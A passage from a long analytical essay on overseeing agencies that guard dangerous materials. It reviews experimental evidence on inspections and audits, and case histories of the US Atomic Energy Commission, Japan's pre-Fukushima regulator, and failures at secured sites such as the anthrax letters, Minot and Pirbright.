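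The experiments don't cleanly isolate the effect of power, though. When a leader had three followers, each lost 20 points, whereas a single follower lost 60, and taking a little from several people may feel less cruel than taking a lot from one. The fourth option gave the leader more choice but also tripled the prize. Both features are common in real abuses of office, so the results are still relevant, but greed and thinly spread harm could explain much of what Bendahan and colleagues attribute to power.

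They also found that power had its largest effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) then examined whether power makes such people more narcissistic, particularly by increasing their sense of entitlement. This tested a possible mechanism but did not repeat the original experiment. The testosterone finding comes from 72 leaders with extra power, so it is a poor basis for choosing an agency's staff.

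These leaders were anonymous, and nobody could question or punish them. Real officials have colleagues and auditors, and they can lose their careers, but they may also control things worth far more than the $98 that the luckiest leader earned. The experiments give a good reason to supervise an agency, but they don't show how much abuse would remain under supervision.

### What a surprise inspection changes

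Inspectors often go where they expect trouble, so comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections look useless or even harmful. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even careful statistical adjustment can give highly inaccurate results. (OSHA is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration.)

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, relative to the uninspected workplaces. Levine (2012) told Congress that he and his co-authors had found no loss of sales, jobs or wages, and no damage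 to employers' ability to stay in business.

Injuries fell on average after inspections, so if some managers relaxed because an inspector had just approved their site, any harm this caused was smaller than the benefit of the visits.

But this tests the effect of an inspection, not of having an agency. The uninspected workplaces were also in California, under the same rules and with the same chance of being inspected. If the agency's existence made every employer in the state a little careless, or fear of an inspection made them all more careful, both groups would change together and the comparison would not show it.

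This experiment resembles an ordinary licensing inspectorate more closely than the others do. But its inspectors looked for hazards that injure people fairly often, and employers knew well from experience what those injuries cost.

### Auditing the auditors in Gujarat

An inspector who works for the firm being inspected has a reason to be lenient. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem after 1996, when its High Court ordered yearly environmental audits of heavily polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the factory and the state regulator.

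Factories shopped around for favourable reports, even though the rules for auditors looked strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but doing the work properly at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

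Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of these to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
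- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

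Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made unannounced back-checks at some of the factories under the old rules. For particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, auditors had reported only 7 per cent of factories over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of their readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

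The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on recruiting more honest people. Some cheating continued, because 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings under the new rules were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings.

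Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee could still take a bribe if there were no back-checks, and without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

There is some evidence about individual parts, but not from random assignment. At the factories under the new rules, reported pollution had been drifting down but jumped just when accuracy pay began. Auditors at the other factories also became more accurate soon after engineers back-checked one of their clients, presumably because the auditors realised it could happen again.

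#### Whether the factories became cleaner

To see whether the more honest reports led factories to pollute less, the researchers measured pollution at 408 factories about six months after the last audits. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of less water pollution. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

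The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth of readings, and most of these factories polluted less but still exceeded the limit. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for pollution far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the factories.

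An agency that wants to copy Gujarat needs credible penalties as well as honest inspectors, because factories there would have had no reason to spend money on cleaner water if the regulator had ignored bad reports.

The experiment supports Tirole's argument that a supervisor needs to gain at least as much from honesty as from silence. Back-checks also serve much of the purpose of Rahman's planted faults, as Duflo and colleagues point out, because pollution varies anyway and nobody has to stage a violation. A protection agency can have a second team recount the vials that the first team counted, without leaving something dangerous on a bench to test the first.

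A back-check works only when the second team can measure the same thing soon afterwards, which is easy for vials and smoke but hard for an agency head's secret plans. Like Tirole's scheme, the method also needs somebody honest in charge. In Gujarat, outside researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money for their fees, and the regulator wanted the truth.

### Road projects, and explaining oneself to an audience

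Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested audits of government spending. More than 600 Indonesian villages were building roads with public money, and the government normally audited about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken had some villages told in advance that they would certainly be audited. Engineers then independently estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the villages' accounts.

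Audits that were certain to happen reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Inviting more villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average. This is useful evidence about a protection agency because the people audited were spending public money, as the agency's managers would. But engineers can dig up a road and measure its gravel, while there is much less to measure when an agency claims to have prevented an attack.

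Audits like these mainly discourage dishonesty. Having to explain a decision doesn't always help staff avoid honest mistakes of judgement. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of the experimental research, found that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. Accountability helps most if people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should care more about accuracy and how people reached the decision than about whether it turned out well.

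Other arrangements can make judgement worse. People who know what their audience thinks tend to lean towards that view, as an inspector might when the chief plainly wants a laboratory to stay open. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right, as a chief might if a committee asks questions only after a disaster.

The emphasis on process suits agencies that guard against rare events, since years may pass before there is any outcome to judge. In the meantime, a committee can ask how an inspector decided that a filter was safe. But the typical experiment in this field is short and uses students, so it is better evidence of how people think through one decision than of an organisation's habits.

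### From frequent small harms to rare large ones

Researchers could not repeat the Californian study with catastrophes as the outcome, because catastrophes are too rare. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one in a given year, and an agency halves that chance. Researchers would need to observe about 470,000 laboratory-years with the agency and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. With 100 laboratories, that would take more than 9,000 years, and about seventy catastrophes would occur in that time.

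Studies of small harms are therefore the only experiments available, and they are informative where small and large harms have the same causes. Neglected air filters may cause a few minor infections before they cause an epidemic, and inspections that reduce the infections probably make an epidemic less likely too. But a 9 per cent fall in injuries from ladders and unguarded machines is almost no evidence about the risk from a virus, and an insider planning a theft may have a perfect safety record.

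The size of an effect can also change as events become rarer, and people probably get worse at watching and searching. They missed far more targets when a target was present 1 per cent of the time than when one was present 50 per cent of the time, and an agency's staff might see one real plot in a career. Detection rates from exercises in which something always happens are therefore likely to be much too high.

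Bribes grow with the stakes too, as in Tirole's model. In Gujarat, the best-paid auditors earned only about $350 more per audit than the worst-paid, in a market where an audit cost a few hundred dollars. Nobody knows whether a proportionally larger bonus would keep an inspector honest if a laboratory stood to lose millions, or if a government threatened the inspector's family.

In Gujarat the worst polluters improved the most, which is a hopeful sign that inspection can improve the most dangerous sites as well as those that were already nearly safe. But those polluters were exceeding a limit that engineers could measure on any working day, and they had seen the regulator punish others for it. The most dangerous laboratory, by contrast, may look ordinary until it has an accident.

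A protection agency could learn more by experimenting on its own routine work. An agency that inspects a thousand laboratories could choose some visits at random, have a second team repeat a fifth of the checks, and vary how often it plants harmless faults. Within a few years it would know which methods find more torn filters and missing vials. It would still have to use what it knows about how epidemics start to argue that fewer torn filters mean fewer epidemics.

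## Case histories of agencies that both promoted and policed a technology

Case histories can cover the decades an agency may take to go wrong, whereas an experiment can follow inspectors for only a year or two. The closest real example of a protection agency with custody is the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). From 1947 until early 1975 it owned plutonium and enriched uranium, kept nuclear secrets and built the country's bombs. For the last twenty of those years it also decided whether private companies' reactors were safe.

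### A legal monopoly

Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* while the United Nations was still debating international ownership of atomic energy. The act gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) many of the powers within the United States that a world authority would have had. The AEC owned every plant that could make enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb, and it owned all of the material. Anyone who already had some lost title to it and was compensated. The AEC could lend material to hospitals and researchers, but never enough for a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards. It had less power over mining, because a company needed a licence to sell or move uranium ore but not to dig it up.

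Five civilian commissioners ran the agency. If the armed forces disagreed with them, the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy could take the dispute to the President. Congress required divisions for research, production, engineering and military application, but none for safety.

Under the 1946 Act, all data about making nuclear weapons or fissile material, or about using that material for power, was automatically secret unless the AEC decided to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because ordinarily information becomes secret only after an official classifies it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from published physics would have had no right to publish it.

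### How the civilians lost the weapons

The AEC was also supposed to keep the finished bombs in peacetime. The armed forces objected that they couldn't plan to use weapons they didn't hold, and over the next fourteen years they got nearly all of them. A short history of the dispute accompanied Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which a White House aide sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961. The main steps were:

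- In August 1950 some non-nuclear bomb parts went to bases in Britain.
- In April 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman authorised a transfer that the AEC's chairman regarded as the end of its civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve.
- In June 1953 President Eisenhower let the military have as many nuclear components as it had non-nuclear ones.
- In 1956 the AEC agreed that military officers could serve as its "custodians" and that aircraft could carry complete weapons.
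- By 1961 presidential orders had left less than 10 per cent of the stockpile under AEC control.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) worried that a real weapon might explode by accident during an exercise, and suggested that crews train with dummy weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that the safety features were adequate and that readiness required real weapons. Eisenhower sided with the military in November 1960, but had it report to the AEC.

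Civilian custody ended gradually, through a series of transfers. A bomb in a distant vault is safer from misuse but less ready for war, and each transfer gave up a little safety for readiness. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the guardians*, a study of how custody changed, treats where to keep a weapon and how ready to keep it as operational decisions, which commanders expect to make themselves. Elected presidents approved the main transfers, so the country kept some civilian control, but it lost a separate agency that could refuse to hand over a bomb until the President ordered it to.

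### Promoter and regulator

In 1954 Congress allowed companies to build nuclear power stations. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over as regulator, the new law gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: to continue making weapons, to promote the private use of atomic energy and to protect the public from its hazards. The NRC's *History* describes how the AEC tried to keep people safe without imposing requirements so heavy that they would slow the industry's growth.

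In 1956, a company wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's own panel of experts doubted that anyone knew enough to be sure it would be safe. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway and kept the panel's report from the public. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody outside the plant came to harm.

The staff who policed reactors were also a small part of the agency. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) called them "weak and undernourished". In 1969 they received $9 million, or 3.8 per cent of what the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors. By 1974 they had $54 million, or 14 per cent. Their budget had grown sixfold while the number of plants running, under construction or planned rose from 104 to 247, so they were no longer severely short of money. But they still relied on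 the development side to manage their safety research, and contractors did most of it in AEC laboratories. In 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the AEC's role was "to perform as a referee serving the public interest", and also that it had a duty to develop new technology vigorously (speech reprinted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8*).

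### Fallout

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began testing bombs in Nevada in 1951, and it was also the government's main judge of whether the fallout was dangerous. After the tests of spring 1953, more than 4,000 sheep that had grazed downwind died. The AEC blamed poor food and cold weather. *The Forgotten Guinea Pigs* (1980), a report by a House subcommittee, concluded that the government had disregarded and suppressed evidence of harm to animals and people.

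While it reassured the public about fallout, the AEC also missed for about a decade the main way that fallout reached children. Cows ate contaminated grass, and their milk carried radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. Harold Knapp, a scientist on the AEC's staff, calculated in the early 1960s that some children had received far larger doses than the agency had assumed. Officials resisted publishing his work but released it in 1963. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would eventually cause between about 11,000 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer, which is usually curable. The range is wide because nobody had measured most of the doses.

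### Experiments on people

In 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate government research between 1944 and 1974. It published its report in October 1995. The most notorious experiment began under the Manhattan Project. Doctors injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, and so how to protect workers. Most of the patients did not know they were being given plutonium. The last injection was in 1947, after the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had taken over from the Manhattan Project.

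In 1947 the AEC's general manager wrote rules requiring patients' consent, but officials did little to spread them. That same year another AEC official told staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits, reasons unrelated to keeping bomb designs from an enemy. The AEC later funded research that included irradiating the testicles of prisoners in Oregon and Washington. The Los Angeles Times (1995) noted that many of the people in these government experiments were black, poor, imprisoned or gravely ill.

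Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive tracer that probably did no physical harm. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgement that the initial secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation.

Uranium miners fared much worse. The AEC bought all the ore they dug and knew that the radon gas in their mines was dangerous, but held that its legal powers began only once the ore left the ground. The advisory committee thought the AEC could have required ventilation in its contracts, and found that at least several hundred miners had died of lung cancer. This is far from a catastrophe that kills millions, but it shows an agency choosing to read its sweeping powers narrowly when safety might have slowed the supply of uranium.

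### Scientists who disagreed

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin studied the health effects of radiation at Livermore, a weapons laboratory that the AEC funded. In 1969 they argued that if everyone in the country received the average dose that federal rules allowed, about 16,000 more people would die of cancer each year. They later doubled the figure. Livermore took away most of Tamplin's staff, and Gofman lost his research money, though officials denied punishing anyone.

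In 1972 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the same dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin had probably exaggerated, though not absurdly. As the AEC pointed out, power stations exposed people to only a tiny part of the permitted dose. Although the AEC's critics lost their positions, they influenced its policy, and in 1971 it proposed much stricter limits on what power stations could release.

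In small-scale tests in Idaho, emergency cooling water failed to reach a model of a reactor's core. At public hearings that began in 1972, several experts from the laboratories of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) testified that they were less confident in the cooling systems than the AEC was. Some worried about their budgets, because the division that developed reactors also paid for reactor safety research.

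An exchange that year shows how promotion could affect a safety decision. Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser, suggested that the AEC stop approving a type of containment that uses a pool of water to condense escaping steam. Such containments could be smaller and cheaper, but Hanauer thought their disadvantages outweighed the savings. Joseph Hendrie, a senior licensing official, found the idea attractive but replied that abandoning an accepted design "could well be the end of nuclear power". The AEC kept approving the design. All three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 had containments of this type, although a stronger one might also have failed after days without cooling.

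### The Joint Committee

On paper, the AEC answered to an unusually strong congressional committee. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, a staff with access to secrets, and the power to write bills. It sometimes used this power well. After the dispute over the Detroit reactor, it helped pass a law making the safety panel's reports public. In 1959 its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, published a Defense Department report showing that fallout was falling from the stratosphere much faster than the AEC had predicted. Officials had tried to keep the report confidential so that the AEC could review it first.

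But the Joint Committee usually complained that the AEC was doing too little. In 1949 most of the commissioners opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, while the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to start one. The committee also drafted the 1954 law that gave the AEC its dual mandate, then spent years urging it to build more reactors. Several of the committee's leading members came from states with large AEC sites, such as New Mexico and Washington.

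The AEC was accountable to the committee in Bovens's sense, because the committee could question it, judge it and impose consequences. But the committee wanted much the same things as the AEC, and secrecy kept other members of Congress from knowing enough to challenge either of them. Outsiders with different interests did more to restrain the AEC. In 1971, for instance, a federal appeals court ordered it to take environmental damage seriously when it licensed power stations.

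### Splitting the agency

By 1974 the energy crisis had given President Nixon a reason to gather energy research into one large agency, and critics of the dual mandate wanted a separate regulator. One bill could do both. The administration's version would have renamed the AEC and kept its regulatory division much as it was. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, which was not part of the Joint Committee, feared that this would preserve the old weaknesses and made several changes:

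- The new regulator would have its own staff to manage safety research.
- The heads of reactor safety, safeguards against theft, and research would have equal rank and report directly to the commissioners.
- It would promptly tell Congress and the public about abnormal events at licensed plants.
- Citizens' groups that opposed a licence would have better access to safety studies.

Safeguards received equal rank because an internal AEC study had found the protection of bomb material in private hands "entirely inadequate". Protection was poor partly because the regulatory division had given reactor safety higher priority. An agency can therefore neglect one possible catastrophe because its staff are busy trying to prevent another, even when they aren't promoting the technology.

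President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974. The NRC and a separate research agency opened in January 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Congress abolished the Joint Committee the same year.

The 1974 breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission separated promotion from regulation only for commercial nuclear power. The Energy Research and Development Administration inherited the weapons plants, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no power to license. An assistant administrator inside the research agency was to check the plants' safety, so a single agency remained responsible for both producing the government's most dangerous material and policing its safety.

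### What civilian control may have prevented

The case for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) rests mostly on disasters that did not happen. No American weapon caused an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion, and no terrorist is known to have built a nuclear bomb.

Civilian custody had at least one clear physical advantage while it lasted. In early bombs, crews could keep the nuclear core separate from the rest of the weapon, and the AEC held the cores. Several American bombers crashed or dropped atomic bombs in 1950, but none had a core installed in its bomb, so none could cause a nuclear explosion. Once aircraft carried complete weapons, safety depended on switches and locks. However, good switches may have been enough, and a military with sole custody might also have stored the cores separately.

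Custody may also have given leaders more time to think. During the Korean War, commanders who wanted to use atomic bombs first had to persuade the President to release them. But Truman had insisted since 1945 that the decision was his, and he might have refused no matter who had custody of the bombs.

The effect of secrecy is even harder to judge. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies who had infiltrated the wartime project before the AEC existed. Britain, which the 1946 Act cut off from American information, tested its own in 1952. Secrecy did not stop governments with good physicists and plenty of money, but it may have delayed poorer countries or small groups. To measure the delay, a historian would need to know who gave up on building a bomb because they lacked a crucial detail, and few such people would leave a record.

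Even if secrecy about bomb designs was worthwhile, it doesn't follow that the AEC needed to hide plutonium injections or argue for years over fallout in milk. An agency could classify weapons designs and still publish health information. In practice, the same officials controlled both, so they could easily keep embarrassing information secret too.

### Japan before Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated nuclear power but belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. It is a useful comparison because its parent ministry had this dual mandate, but the agency had no weapons or custody role. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and knocked out its electricity. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

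The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The commission gave specific examples:

- In 1993 a second official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, told power companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all electricity. It then asked the companies to write the justification.
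- From 2006 the regulator and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off its power. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, and gave no specific order.
- Regulators asked the companies what they wanted before introducing new rules.

This looks more like regulatory capture than obedience to the ministry. TEPCO knew more about its reactors than the regulator, whose officials often moved on to other posts in the ministry. But the ministry also wanted the reactors to keep running, so an official who resisted TEPCO could expect little support from superiors. In an earlier scandal, the authorities gave TEPCO the name of a whistle-blower, an engineer who had inspected its reactors and reported in 2000 that the company had hidden damage.

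Foreign experts did not see the danger clearly either. In 2007, reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged that the regulator was effectively independent of the ministry's nuclear promoters, though they suggested making this clearer in law.

Japan's government replaced both safety bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. Parliament approves its five commissioners, and a "no-return rule" generally stops its staff from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority can make old plants meet new standards. All of the country's reactors had to pass a new review, and in 2024 the authority formally rejected one for the first time, Tsuruga 2, because it couldn't rule out an active fault under the reactor.

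The separation is incomplete. In 2023 the government moved the rules on how long reactors may run from the safety law to a law that the economy ministry administers. The authority accepted the change by four votes to one.

### Two agencies known for their failures

People study the AEC and Japan's old regulator largely because they failed, so the two cases can't show how often a dual mandate ends badly. The US Navy's reactor programme has built, run and policed its own reactors since the 1950s, and reports no reactor accident in that time. Its task is narrow, and its only customer is the Navy, whose sailors sleep a few metres from the machinery. This may be why the dual mandate has weakened its oversight less than it weakened the AEC's.

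Separation does not guarantee safety either. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC's chairman at the time was Hendrie, who had defended the containment design in 1972. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure acceptable safety, and found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy had persisted at the NRC.

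Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary commission on Fukushima, also blamed habits in Japanese culture, such as reluctance to question authority. But Onagawa, another Japanese nuclear plant with the same regulator, was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a tsunami of similar height. It shut down safely, mainly because its owner had chosen decades earlier to build on higher ground. This weakens the cultural explanation and shows that a careful company can make up for a poor regulator.

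The best evidence against the dual mandate comes from individual decisions. Hendrie wrote that a safety change might end nuclear power, and Japanese officials asked companies to justify the rule that the companies preferred. In such cases the conflict of interest is visible in the reasoning and need not be inferred from the accident. It is still unclear how many accidents separating promotion from regulation would prevent, but separation need not be expensive. The Senate committee expected the two new agencies to cost only about $4 million a year more than the old arrangement. The larger drawback is that a separate regulator may know less about the technology, which is why the committee guaranteed the NRC access to the research agency's information and laboratories.

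## Accidents, thefts and leaks at secured government sites

The Atomic Energy Commission and Japan's old nuclear regulator both had a motive to be lax about safety. Other guarded institutions had much less motive to be lax, yet they lost track of nuclear missiles, mailed live anthrax to colleagues and lost hacking tools that hostile states then used. Official inquiries into most of these incidents describe in detail how a site released something dangerous that it held. None of the incidents came close to killing millions of people, but they are the best available record of how safeguards around very dangerous things fail.

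### The anthrax letters

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax spores. The letters went to news organisations, including NBC News and the New York Post, and to two US senators. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), 22 people developed anthrax and five died.

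KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) reports that FBI investigators worked on the anthrax case for more than 600,000 hours. They concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, the army's main laboratory for defence against germ weapons. Ivins had examined some of the attack spores for the FBI. He died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. When the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, it said he had acted alone.

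Much of the scientific case concerned a flask in Ivins's care. Some spores from the letters grew into odd-looking colonies because they carried mutations. The FBI tested about a thousand samples from laboratories for four of these mutations, found all four in only eight samples, and traced all eight to the flask. The Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the official summary as saying that investigators had "conclusively" identified the batch by 2007.

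The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, was less sure. Its committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories use in research, and that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from the flask. But it judged that the science alone could not settle their source. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the committee thought the FBI had not explored this possibility rigorously enough. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone. It also had evidence of Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, his emails and his possible motives.

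Even a perfect match would have identified only the flask, not the person, because more than a hundred people had access to its contents. The case against Ivins never went to trial. The FBI had also spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the same institute, before clearing him. The government paid him several million dollars to settle his lawsuit.

The doubt about Ivins matters less for judging secured laboratories, though, than it would at a trial. Even if he was innocent, the Ames strain suggests that whoever sent the anthrax got it, directly or indirectly, from a laboratory. The evidence that a defensive research programme supplied the anthrax is therefore stronger than the evidence that Ivins posted it, although neither is conclusive.

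If the FBI was right about Ivins, vetting failed badly. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records and concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. He had given the army permission to see the records, but nobody followed up properly.

### Safeguards that everybody assumed were working

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were preparing to load twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were going to Louisiana to be retired and should all have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear warheads.

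Air Force rules required several crews to check the missiles on the way from the storage building to the bomber. They skipped the checks or did them badly, and the navigator looked only at the missiles under one wing, which were the dummies. The bomber was parked overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Louisiana the next day and sat there for about nine hours before another crew noticed the warheads, which had been missing for roughly 36 hours without anyone realizing it.

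Independent checks would almost never all miss the same error, so a shared habit is a much more likely explanation than bad luck, and the inquiries found one. The Air Force's own investigators blamed eroded weapons-handling standards at both bases. A Defense Science Board task force, led by the retired general Larry Welch, described a long decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the Cold War. Staff had replaced formal procedures with quicker informal ones, which worked until somebody picked up the wrong missiles.

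An accidental nuclear explosion was extremely unlikely, because the warheads had safety devices to prevent one. Theft and a crash that scattered plutonium were more realistic dangers. The Air Force later created a separate command for its nuclear bombers and missiles, so that looking after them would no longer compete with so many other duties.

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores much of America's highly enriched uranium. The oldest, Megan Rice, was an 82-year-old nun. They cut through the fences, reached the wall of the main uranium store, painted slogans on it and hit it with hammers.

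The Department of Energy's inspector general found that the equipment had detected the intruders. But false alarms were so frequent that guards had stopped treating alarms as urgent, and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. The inspector general criticised the "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response. Federal officials on the site had known about the backlog of repairs, but said they no longer felt able to intervene because of a policy of letting contractors check their own performance.

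The activists never got inside the store, and armed thieves would have faced thicker walls and more guards, so the break-in is weak evidence that somebody could have stolen uranium. It is much better evidence that guards can fail to respond properly to alarms when real intrusions are rare, just as volunteers in Wolfe's search experiments often missed targets that rarely appeared.

#### Anthrax that should have been dead

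The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, helps regulate laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and runs several of its own. In June 2014, one of its laboratories in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them. A scientist checked the extracts after 24 hours and found no growth, but this was too soon to be sure the bacteria were dead. The laboratory then sent the extracts to two other CDC laboratories that had no equipment for handling live anthrax.

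The CDC discovered the mistake by luck. A jammed door on a sterilising machine had kept staff from destroying the test plates, so they put the plates back into the incubator. About a week later, somebody saw bacteria growing on them. Dozens of employees might have breathed in spores, and many took antibiotics, but nobody fell ill. The CDC concluded that the main cause was the lack of an approved written plan for the experiment. A senior scientist reviewing such a plan could have noticed that the method was unproven for anthrax spores.

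The CDC published its findings in July 2014, but the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah kept shipping anthrax with a similar fault. Dugway irradiated spores to kill them, then supplied them to laboratories developing detectors and other defences. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that its supposedly dead sample could grow. A Pentagon review that July found that 86 laboratories had received live spores over about a decade. The total later rose to nearly 200, some of them abroad, though again nobody fell ill.

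Dugway had tested only a small part of each batch for live spores. Suppose twenty spores in a batch survive the radiation and the laboratory tests a random 5 per cent of the liquid. It will miss all twenty about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰) and declare the batch dead. The Pentagon's reviewers found no single cause for the failures, but they blamed weak scientific standards for both killing the spores and testing whether they were dead. Army investigators later criticised Dugway's leaders for a complacent atmosphere in which they played down earlier mistakes.

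These two failures are especially relevant to a protection agency. The CDC and Dugway were both working on defences against anthrax, and their staff took fewer precautions with the samples because they believed an earlier step had made them safe.

### A leaking drain at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007, British vets confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from the village of Pirbright. The disease rarely affects people, but it spreads so easily among cattle, sheep and pigs that an outbreak in 2001 had led to the slaughter of more than six million animals. The strain dated from the 1960s and was otherwise found only in laboratories and vaccine factories. At Pirbright, the Institute for Animal Health did research for the government, and on the same site the company Merial grew the virus in large quantities to make vaccine.

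The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that waste water containing live virus had probably leaked from old drains leading to the site's final treatment plant. Heavy rain then probably helped bring the virus to the surface, and lorries from a building project carried contaminated soil on their wheels along a road near the farm. Merial was the more likely source because it worked with far more virus, but the investigators could not prove it.

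People at the site had known for years that the drains needed replacing, and had argued about who would pay. The agriculture department, Defra, licensed and inspected the site and was also a major customer of the institute's research, so it had an interest in both the safety of the drains and the cost of the work. An official review by Iain Anderson in 2008 criticised this double role. Nobody has shown that Defra ignored the drains to save money, but a regulator that didn't have to help pay could have ordered the repairs before the others agreed on who would.

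The government followed the advice of another review, by Bill Callaghan, and moved inspections to the Health and Safety Executive. The outbreak reached eight farms and cost the government and the livestock industry well over £100 million. It was tiny compared with the 2001 outbreak, partly because the authorities stopped livestock movements much sooner.

A human virus escaped in much the same way in 2004, when researchers caught SARS at a national virology institute in Beijing, part of China's disease control agency. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse. The outbreak reached nine people before contact tracing and quarantine ended it. Chinese officials blamed experiments with virus that staff had not fully killed, the same error that the CDC made with anthrax ten years later. The Beijing error killed someone outside the laboratory because SARS spreads between people, which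 anthrax almost never does.

### Hacking tools that got out

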